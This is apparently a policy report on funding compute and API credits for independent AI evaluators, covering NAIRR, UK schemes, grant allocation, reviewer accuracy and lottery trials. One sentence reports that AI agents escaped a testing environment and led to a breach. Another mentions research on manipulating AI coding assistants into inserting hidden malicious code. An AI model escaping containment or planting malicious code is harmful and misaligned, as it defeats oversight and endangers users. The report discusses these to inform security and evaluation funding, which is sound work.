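At least two reviewers assess each full proposal. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines or services. Every organisation that supplies these resources has a representative on the committee. Applicants who want only government-funded computing can ask that the companies not see their proposals. An evaluator who wants a company's API credits cannot ask for this, so the company may learn about the test before it begins.

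### API credits from the companies under test

Evaluators who test closed models depend on the API credits companies contribute to NAIRR. The NSF lists what each company promised during the pilot. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, which is the closest thing in NAIRR to a fund for evaluators. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits and access to models, including OpenAI's. Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers, but only for work related to climate change. IBM contributed datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust.

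OpenAI's $1 million would pay for a fairly large number of runs, about 2,000 at the HAL study's average of about $490 for one model on one benchmark. But the offer was for the whole pilot, not for each year, and evaluators who wanted to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's would need credits from somewhere else. It is unclear how much of the money evaluators used, or whether OpenAI will renew the offer now that the pilot is ending.

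Michael and Middelkoop reproduce a request for API credits that they rate as excellent. The applicants ran a public data service and wanted GPT-4o to answer users' questions. They expected to need 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, at $5 and $15 per million:

monthly cost = (50 × $5) + (75 × $15) = $1,375

That is $16,500 a year, though the applicants made a small mistake, calculating $1,335 a month and asking for $16,000. An evaluator could estimate the cost of a test in the same way, after a few trial runs to measure how many tokens each task takes. The $16,500 is close to the $17,800 maximum for AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks described earlier, so a large test of one model is well within the range of requests that reviewers see.

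### A test of knots

KnotGym, from Cornell University, shows what a small allocation can support. *Knot So Simple* (Chen and Artzi, 2025) describes it as a test of spatial reasoning in which an AI system moves a simulated rope. The system sees a picture of the rope next to a picture of a goal knot. For each pull, it chooses a point on the rope and a direction, and it has 50 pulls to reach the goal. The three tasks are untangling a knot into a simple loop, tying a knot from a loop, and turning one knot into another.

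The software decides whether the system has succeeded by comparing Gauss codes. To write a knot's Gauss code, one follows the rope all the way round, numbers each crossing, and notes whether the rope passes over (+) or under (−) at that point. The two ropes can look quite different as long as their codes match. With n crossings, the number of possible codes is:

(2n − 1)!! × 2ⁿ

The double exclamation mark means multiplying only the odd numbers, so 5!! = 5 × 3 × 1 = 15. There are 12 possible codes with two crossings, 120 with three and 1,680 with four. Researchers can therefore make the test harder in clear steps and check whether a system trained on simple knots can handle complicated ones.

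Chen and Artzi tried three methods that learn by practice and one commercial model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano. The best learning method untangled 93% of knots with two crossings and 89% of those with four. Another's success rate fell from 66% with two crossings to 37% with four. GPT-4.1-nano untangled at most 21% of knots with two crossings, compared with 11% for random pulls. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents KnotGym as the product of a start-up allocation and says that the researchers used NAIRR machines to train and evaluate several approaches.

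A small grant of GPU time makes sense for a project like this. The researchers had a clear question and a lot of training to run, and they released the test for anyone to use. But a start-up allocation covers only one resource, so they presumably needed other funding for their queries to GPT-4.1-nano.

It is hard to tell how much the allocation added, because the NSF does not give the number of GPU-hours or say what the researchers would have done without them. Some of the results may be older than the grant, since the paper first appeared in May 2025 and Michael and Middelkoop were still calling start-up allocations new that September. KnotGym is also an example of academic benchmarking rather than auditing, because it measures a general ability and does not check a developer's claims about a product.

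### How many projects concern evaluation

The number of NAIRR projects has grown quickly. The NSF counted more than 600 research teams by NAIRR's second anniversary and more than 800 research projects by September 2026. Bruch's figure of about 900 includes educators. These counts are not strictly comparable, because one team can have several projects.

The NSF does not seem to have published the share that concerns evaluation or safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions work on the safety and security of language models, but also a project that used satellite images to map permafrost. Of the five projects the NSF highlights in its anniversary article, three are at least close to evaluation. One is KnotGym. In another, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate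 AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The third, at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine the internal calculations of large language models.

The NSF chose the five projects to impress readers, so three out of five is not a reliable estimate of the overall share. A researcher could work out the real figure fairly easily by reading about 800 abstracts and counting the evaluations, because NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and resources of every project. The list would also show how many evaluations received API credits and how many received only machine time.

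### British supercomputers for start-ups

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of national supercomputers, including Isambard and Dawn. Start-ups can apply for time on them through the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which also invests in AI companies. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Offer Beyond Investment* sets a maximum of 1 million GPU-hours for each start-up. Assessors consider the company's strategic relevance to the UK, growth plans, research quality and need for large amounts of computing. "Trust & assurance" is one of the focus areas, so for-profit evaluators are eligible, but the latest round has closed.

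In its first three months the offer attracted over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). At the price of $2.50 an hour used earlier for an H100, that would cost:

67 million × $2.50 = $167.5 million

The average application was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, worth nearly $840,000. Meeting all the requests would take about 7,650 GPUs running continuously for a year. In June 2026 the fund doubled the computing available to start-ups, but it did not say how much had been available before or how many applicants had received any.

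Evaluators were probably a small part of this demand. The fund's description of the applicants includes companies that build AI models, drug discovery platforms and cybersecurity tools, but none that assess AI systems. The offer also suits evaluators poorly. Testing one new design on The Well takes 960 GPU-hours, so the maximum award would cover more than 1,000 such tests. A firm with more modest plans might not meet the requirement to show a large computing need. The offer better suits a firm that retrains open-weight models to see whether their safeguards still work, or that studies their internals on a large scale.

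The fund's other schemes may be more useful to for-profit evaluators. It has up to £100 million for buying AI products from small companies, and one of its first four challenges is to find ways to assess and reduce the risks of particular AI agents. A firm that won such a contract would gain a paying customer and keep its intellectual property.

The Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offered grants of £1 million to £9 million for datasets and automated laboratories, again with assurance as a focus area. An evaluator could perhaps have used a grant to build a large collection of test questions. The programme normally pays up to half the costs of a commercial project. It may pay up to 70%, but only if the project would not go ahead at a lower rate and the applicant asks for no more than necessary. These conditions are a direct attempt to avoid funding work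 that would happen anyway, though officials have to rely partly on what applicants tell them. The first round had £9 million in total, so it could make at most nine awards.

### British money for assurance

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund should be the most relevant British scheme, since the government announced it in the roadmap that identified the assurance market's four barriers. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the fund's purposes as research, pilot projects, prototypes and new assurance methods, with a focus on highly capable systems. It does not list computing, although a pilot project could presumably include some.

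In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which the police had asked to test live facial recognition. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a central pillar of the Assurance Innovation Fund. The government's public descriptions leave unclear whether the centre's budget comes out of the fund's £11 million. If it does, only £500,000 remains for everyone else, including firms that hope to win a grant. If the two sums are separate, the total is £21.5 million.

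There is no public sign that any of this money has reached independent evaluators as compute. The centre will offer technical expertise and support to businesses, start-ups and researchers who develop assurance tools. This support may suit ordinary assurance firms, but it does little for a small group that cannot afford the compute for long agent tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute has given out cash more directly, through its Systemic AI Safety Grants. These provided up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting the infrastructure and institutions that use AI, or at most £4 million in total. More than 300 universities, businesses and nonprofits from the UK and abroad applied.

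A second scheme, the Alignment Project, funds both staff and computing for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. Neither scheme is specifically for evaluators, but both avoid the main weakness of NAIRR, which can give a group computing without staff to use it.

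These grants were also much harder to win. About one in 13 applications to the Alignment Project succeeded, as did fewer than one in 15 for the systemic safety grants. By April 2025, NAIRR had approved 350 of just over 600 requests (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). Budget sizes and types of applicant must explain some of the difference, but it suggests that American researchers with funded staff can get free computing fairly easily, while money for staff remains scarce.

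### Demand for something free

The NSF writes that the NAIRR pilot has shown both the demand for a national approach and its impact. The number of users and requests is good evidence of demand, but only for free compute. A founder who would never pay $2.50 for a GPU-hour may still request 335,000 of them if he only has to fill in a form. Meeting the British requests at commercial prices would cost $167.5 million, but the applicants may value the hours at much less.

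Applicants also tend to ask for more than their projects need. On XSEDE, a shared supercomputer network, reviewers recommended granting about 68% of the computing time that the average project requested. The same cut would reduce the British requests to about 45 million hours, worth $114 million.

Individual requests can be much further off. Michael and Middelkoop criticise a request for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The experiments it describes add up to fewer than 6,000 GPU-hours. The applicants may have planned to repeat them many times, but did not say so.

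The figures could also be too low for evaluators, because counts of requests leave out those who don't apply. An evaluator who needs API credits has no reason to apply for supercomputer time, and a new American firm without a federal grant usually cannot apply to NAIRR.

Counts of approved projects are even less informative about impact. The NSF says that many NAIRR teams did research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. This is plausible for teams at small universities, but the NSF does not compare NAIRR teams with similar teams that received no computing from the programme. NAIRR requires its users to have research funding already, so some could probably have bought at least part of the computing themselves.

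Antypas, who directed the NSF office responsible for the NAIRR pilot, said in 2025 that a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessments. NAIRR's reviewers judge how much computing each project needs, and the committee may then reduce the amount because a machine is full. If the NSF published both the recommended and awarded amounts, economists could produce better evidence by repeating Boudou and McKeon's XSEDE study for NAIRR.

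The NSF could also ask unsuccessful applicants whether they went ahead anyway, as researchers asked those who lost the Dutch voucher lottery. Selection bias would make the grants look more useful than they are, but if most rejected evaluators had found computing elsewhere within a few months, that would be strong evidence that the grants mainly replace other money.

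## How compute grants for evaluators should be allocated

A government running a compute programme for evaluators would have to decide who gets compute and how much. Most research funders ask experts to rank applicants, which can take months and a lot of skilled people's time. Before doing this, a funder should know how much choosing well improves the results.

### What a good choice is worth

Imagine three groups that share one machine. Each group's output of useful results is:

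output = a × √(share of the machine)

The number *a* measures how good a group is, and the three groups have values of 1, 2 and 3. Because a group's output is proportional to the square root of its share, doubling the share raises output by only 41%.

| How the funder splits the machine | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.46 |
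| In the best way | 1/14 | 4/14 | 9/14 | 3.74 |
| All to the strongest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| In the best way, but with the order reversed | 9/14 | 4/14 | 1/14 | 2.67 |

The best split gives each group a share proportional to a². Before subtracting the cost of the review, it yields only 8% more than an equal split, even though the funder knows exactly how good each group is and the strongest is three times as good as the weakest.

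A funder that knows less can easily do worse than an equal split. If it handed out the shares of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 at random, total output would average 3.21, about 7% below the equal split. To match the equal split, it would have to get the order exactly right about half the time and guess the rest of the time. A funder with rough information should therefore keep the shares much closer to equal.

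The answer changes if tests have a minimum size. Suppose every test needs at least 40% of the machine. An equal split then yields nothing, because each group gets only 33%. The funder does best by giving 60% to the strongest group and 40% to the middle one, which yields 3.59. Picking two groups at random and giving each half the machine would yield 2.83 on average, so knowing which groups are best now raises the yield by 27%.

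Funders should therefore give small grants to many groups with little review, as long as each grant covers a complete test. They should give large grants to a few carefully chosen groups, and pay for the whole test or none of it. Of the tests priced earlier, one evaluation on The Well costs about $2,400 and one PaperBench run about $9,500. A $10,000 starter grant would cover either test, but not if the money were split equally among ten groups.

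### How well reviewers predict results

The best-known evidence on reviewers comes from medical research. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that had scored in the top fifth. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in the grants' productivity. If the agency had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of those whose papers were later in the more cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Among grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

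Reviewers can still be useful despite these figures. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. They left out the weaker proposals, where the scores probably matter more, and had no results for proposals the agency rejected.

Rejected conference papers offer a way round this last problem, because many appear elsewhere and are cited anyway. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading AI conference. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the extra ones by average reviewer score would have selected papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw. Reviewers of AI research can therefore predict which rejected work will do well modestly better than chance. Their advantage may be smaller for grants, because grant reviewers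 read plans rather than finished papers. Wang could also find later citations for only 70% of the papers.

Some funders use golden tickets, which let a single enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang simulated this by choosing papers with one score that was unusually high relative to their average, and these papers did no better than papers chosen by lottery. Real reviewers might make better choices than the simulated ones.

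Luck also matters a lot near the cut-off. An Australian study that Wang cites estimated that, with different reviewers, 59% of the 620 successful proposals would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

Reviewers can check a request for computing hours by comparing it with trial runs or adding up the planned experiments, as with the oversized NAIRR request mentioned earlier. I expect reviewers to judge how many hours a plan needs better than they judge its merit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

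### Six ways to share out computing

| Method | How it works | How applicants can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Experts score proposals and the funder pays for the best | Promise more than they can deliver, or write to suit the reviewers' tastes |
| Review with formula cuts | Experts recommend amounts, and a formula shrinks them to fit the machines | Ask for too much, or split one project into several |
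| Starter grants | Every eligible applicant gets a small amount after a short application | Apply again through colleagues |
| Lottery | Experts remove weak proposals and a draw decides among the rest | Enter many proposals that are just good enough |
| Matched vouchers | The funder pays a fixed part of the bill and the recipient pays the rest | Inflate the bill with a friendly supplier, or get an AI company to pay their part |
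| Priced credits | Recipients get a budget and spend it at posted prices | Hoard credits, or waste them before they expire |

Cutting requests by formula rewards exaggeration. An applicant who expects to lose 40% can ask for 1.67 times what the project needs and still receive enough. If everyone does this, the cuts get deeper and honest applicants receive less. Reviewers can remove some of the padding before the cuts, as they did on XSEDE. Its successor, ACCESS, also cuts large awards more than small ones, which gives applicants a reason to split their projects. ACCESS therefore generally allows one project per research grant and asks close collaborators to apply together.

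In its 2024 competition for use of national research computers, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada gave processor time only to applications that scored above 2 out of 5, and used a formula to scale each award by the application's score and the size of the request. The average score was 3.9, so the minimum probably excluded few applicants.

For evaluators, the worst feature of formula cuts is that they may leave an award too small to run the test. A funder could ask applicants to state the smallest useful award, then grant at least that much or nothing. Applicants would have less reason to exaggerate this minimum, because a higher figure would make them more likely to get nothing.

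Starter grants mostly spare funders from having to predict how well a group will use its compute. ACCESS asks for only an abstract for its smallest awards and one page for the next size up, and usually decides within two weeks. It releases half of the credits upfront and the rest after a progress report of up to three pages. The funder can then judge a group by what it did with the first half, which should be a better guide than a proposal.

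To prevent repeat applications, the funder has to know who is applying. ACCESS requires an email address from a recognised organisation, and since 2025 it has excluded people who are self-employed or have no affiliation. The same rule in a programme for evaluators would shut out freelance red-teamers. Such a programme could instead accept a previously published test as proof that the applicant is genuine.

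Lotteries save reviewers from having to rank nearly equal proposals, and Fang and colleagues suggest one for proposals in the top fifth. But lotteries can attract many more applicants. After the British Academy introduced one for its small research grants, applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. About 60% pass the quality check, so roughly 660 now enter the draw. Some of the new applicants may be good researchers whom the old system discouraged, but reviewers still have to read all 1,100 proposals. Limiting each group to one entry would help reduce that number.

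A simple draw also ignores everything reviewers know about the proposals that pass the quality bar. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw can fund a weak proposal while a clearly better one loses. The bar is also arbitrary. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used real review data to show that a one-point change in a single review could change an applicant's chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points.

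Their solution is to make the chance of winning rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses w, which determines how much the score affects an applicant's chance of a grant, and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In an example with four applicants and two grants, w is 2 and b is −0.6. An applicant with a score of 0.4 has a 20% chance and one with 0.7 has an 80% chance. The strongest applicant has a 100% chance and the weakest has none, so the four chances add up to two.

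Matched vouchers help reviewers choose projects because applicants must put in some of their own money. A firm that pays $2,500 towards a $10,000 test presumably expects the test to be useful. But a poor university group with an excellent idea may be unable to afford the $2,500, which a rich firm could spend even on a mediocre one. Requiring a small contribution need not do much harm, since the Manchester vouchers required one and most of the projects still would not have gone ahead so soon without the voucher.

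After choosing recipients, a funder can use priced credits to influence how they use computing. ACCESS recipients exchange credits for time on particular machines at set rates, so a funder could charge more for the chips in greatest demand. Chameleon's *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2026) describes an experiment in which 90 people played a game about choosing computers for research jobs. Showing players how much energy each choice used had no effect, but charging them for it cut their energy use by 40% on average. This was only a game, but evaluators would probably respond to prices too. A group with a fixed budget would have a reason to try cheaper set-ups first, which would not have reduced its accuracy on Online Mind2Web.

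Credits need an expiry date so that the funder can give unused computing to someone else. But ACCESS may reduce a project's next large award if much of the last one went unused, which encourages recipients to use up their remaining hours on pointless runs. It would be better to let them return unused hours early without penalty.

The method of allocation should vary with the grant. I would give starter grants of about $10,000 to any qualified evaluator and release the second half only if they make progress. Reviewers' time is better spent on large grants, and they should choose by lottery between applications they cannot rank. Established firms should pay part of the cost, and all recipients should get credits they can spend on several kinds of computing.

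### Grants, contracts and government testing

Some evaluations shouldn't depend on grants at all. In their memo for the Oxford Martin School, Thurnherr and colleagues set out eight criteria for deciding who should develop a test. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise it requires
- whether the work needs secret information
- how urgent it is
- whether the developer of the test has a good reason to want the risk prevented

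The other four concern the method: how much model access it needs, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes and how easily the government can check that the test works.

One proposal has the government choose evaluators in two steps. It first rules out anyone without the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. It then asks which of the remaining candidates would be fastest and sufficiently independent. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should be able to judge whether its test is any good.

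| What the test examines | Who should develop it, according to Thurnherr and colleagues | What a compute grant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with deep access to the model | Government | Nothing, because the work may need classified information |
| Whether a model helps people misuse public biological information, comparing people with and without the model | Several outside groups on grants, and perhaps AI companies by law | Little, because most of the cost is biologists and participants |
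| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using only its answers | Several outside groups on grants, and perhaps AI companies by law | A lot, if agents need long attempts |

I added the last column, which shows that a test can suit a grant without suiting a *compute* grant. The memo is about developing tests, but most of the computing is used to run them. A university could use a grant to develop a test, and a firm could then run it under contract.

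Thurnherr and colleagues see contracts as a way for government and outside experts to develop a test together, especially when the government has secret information and the experts have rare skills. The government can supervise contract work more easily than grant work, but coordination takes time and money. None of the memo's worked examples ends in a contract.

Contracts also suit routine testing. If a government wants the same five tests run on every important model within 30 days of release, it can specify exactly what it needs and refuse to pay for late work. The price can include compute, so no separate grant is necessary. A contract also makes more sense than a grant when the results have to stay confidential, because the government can still read them.

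Grants are better when nobody yet knows what to test, as the US Air Force competitions described earlier suggest. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, similarly recommends fast grants for basic research and, where the goal is clear, advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if somebody makes it). He notes that more than 10% of projects in an earlier fast-grant programme had links to transformative results, but it is hard to know whether that is good without the figure for ordinary grants.

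### Conditions and what they cost

Every condition on a grant reduces the grant's value because staff must spend time meeting it. If meeting the conditions takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the cost is $2,000. That is 2% of a $100,000 grant but 20% of a $10,000 one, so starter grants should have very few conditions.

The most useful rule for evaluators would let them switch between GPU-hours and API credits as their plans change, but it could leave the funder with idle machines. If the funder has reserved 100,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each and recipients exchange a fifth of them for API credits, it could lose $50,000 unless it finds other users. It would also have to buy credits from several AI companies, preferably without telling them who will use the credits.

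Funding staff is more expensive. An engineer at $200,000 a year costs as much as 21 PaperBench runs. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that extra computing also requires people who can use it well, and note that many economists prefer cash to aid in kind. Before making its largest awards, ACCESS checks whether applicants have enough people to do the work. A funder of evaluators could do the same, and pay for a missing engineer or share one among several small groups.

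Publishing full logs lets other evaluators reuse expensive runs, but it also exposes the test questions to developers. Private data and dangerous material have to be removed before publication. For firms, the main drawback is that they can no longer sell what they have published. Public programmes already ask companies to accept some of this loss. ACCESS does not support confidential work, and *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that companies can use EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputers, only if they commit to publishing their results.

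Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover both reviewers and recipients. ACCESS bars reviewers from judging requests from their own institution, their former students or their recent collaborators. Committee members who apply for one of the largest awards have to miss the meeting that considers it. Recipients of an evaluation grant should also disclose any fees, free credits or shares they have received from the companies they test. The field is so small that barring everyone with ties to a developer could exclude many of the best-qualified people. Disclosure does much less harm than exclusion, so I would exclude only people with a direct financial interest in the result.

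Requiring firms to match the grant lets a funder support more projects. With $1 million, it could pay for ten $100,000 projects in full or half the cost of twenty. But the firms that can't find $50,000 are likely to be young, and young firms gained the most from the energy grants Howell studied. The funder could exempt firms in their first two or three years and ask for a larger match as they grow. It should also forbid AI companies from supplying the firm's share, or matching will make evaluators more dependent on the companies they assess.

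Security matters most for tests where an agent attempts something dangerous. The breach of Hugging Face in July began when OpenAI's own agents escaped a testing environment, so a small university group should not assume that it can contain such agents on an ordinary cloud account. Isolated machines and staff to watch them are expensive. Sharing one secure facility would be cheaper for many groups, although they might have to queue for it. The people on a project need vetting too. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes the lead researcher responsible for vetting everyone who joins, which costs the funder little but depends on how careful that researcher is.

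Some precautions, such as a weekly spending limit, take very little effort. The thief who stole METR's API key spent about $600,000 in three weeks. A limit of $10,000 a week would have kept the loss to $30,000, though METR would have had to raise the limit whenever it ran a very large test.

Finally, someone has to check that recipients use the computing for what they promised. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academics and nonprofits to use subsidised computing well, but they still want oversight because badly supervised science funding has sometimes paid for unethical or overly risky research.

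Grantees' use of compute has to be monitored without spying on their research. Machine operators already know how much computing each customer uses. Training a model and running one for customers also produce different patterns of network traffic, so an operator may be able to tell that a project has started training a large model without looking at its data. Closer monitoring could reveal private information or an evaluator's unpublished tests, which would be especially awkward if the operator were a cloud company that also sells AI models. Checking total use for every project, and inspecting only the largest or most dangerous ones, seems a reasonable compromise.

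### Using a lottery to measure the effect

If reviewers can't tell which of two applicants is better, choosing between them at random costs almost nothing and lets the funder measure what its grants achieve. The trial would work like this:

1. Reviewers reject unsound proposals and fund any that are clearly outstanding.
2. The funder draws lots among the rest and records each applicant's chance of winning.
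3. It follows winners and losers for a year or more and counts the same things for both, such as published assessments or confirmed flaws.
4. It compares everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who never used their grant.

If all applicants in the draw have the same chance, the funder can compare the two groups directly. If better proposals have a higher chance, as in the method Goldberg and colleagues propose, the funder has to compare applicants whose chances were similar or adjust for the difference in their chances.

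The main question is how many applicants the trial needs. Say the funder wants to know whether a group publishes at least one independent assessment within a year. If p₁ is the proportion that would do so without a grant and p₂ the proportion with one, the number needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If 30% would publish without a grant and 50% with one, n is 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 91.

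| Publish without a grant | Publish with a grant | Applicants needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 182 |
| 30% | 40% | 706 |

Applicants have little reason to answer questions from a funder that turned them down. If a fifth of them drop out of the study, the trial would need about 228 applicants instead of 182. At $10,000 each, grants for the 114 winners would cost $1.14 million. The funder would presumably spend that money on grants anyway, so the added cost of the trial is the follow-up. The funder can keep dropout low by counting public reports, which it can find without the applicants' help.

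A funding lottery in New Zealand was too small to show whether winning a grant led researchers to publish more. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 health researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.67 to 1.39. From the width of that range, I estimate that the trial had a good chance of detecting only increases of about 70% or more. Detecting a 20% increase would have taken roughly 720 researchers.

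It would be hard to find 228 similar evaluators in one country in a single round. The UK's Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications, but it covered a wider field and offered money for staff. A funder could combine several rounds or run the same trial with other governments. It should enter each group once, rather than entering each proposed test separately. Otherwise, a group that received computing for one test could move its own money to another that was not funded, and the comparison would understate the grant's effect.

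The funder should also ask unsuccessful applicants whether they ran their tests anyway and who paid for them. The answers would show how much of the winners' work would not have happened without the grants.

The NSF would be well placed to run such a trial because it already funds NAIRR. Its new Office of Metascience, which studies how science works, will assess new initiatives, and the NSF plans structured experiments with review methods and funding speed. *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*, by the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress, provides a roadmap for testing lotteries.

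A larger trial could give a third group of applicants cash instead of computing. The two kinds of grant are likely to differ less in effect from each other than from no grant. If 50% of applicants given computing published and 60% of those given cash did, the trial would need about 384 applicants in each of those two groups to detect the difference.
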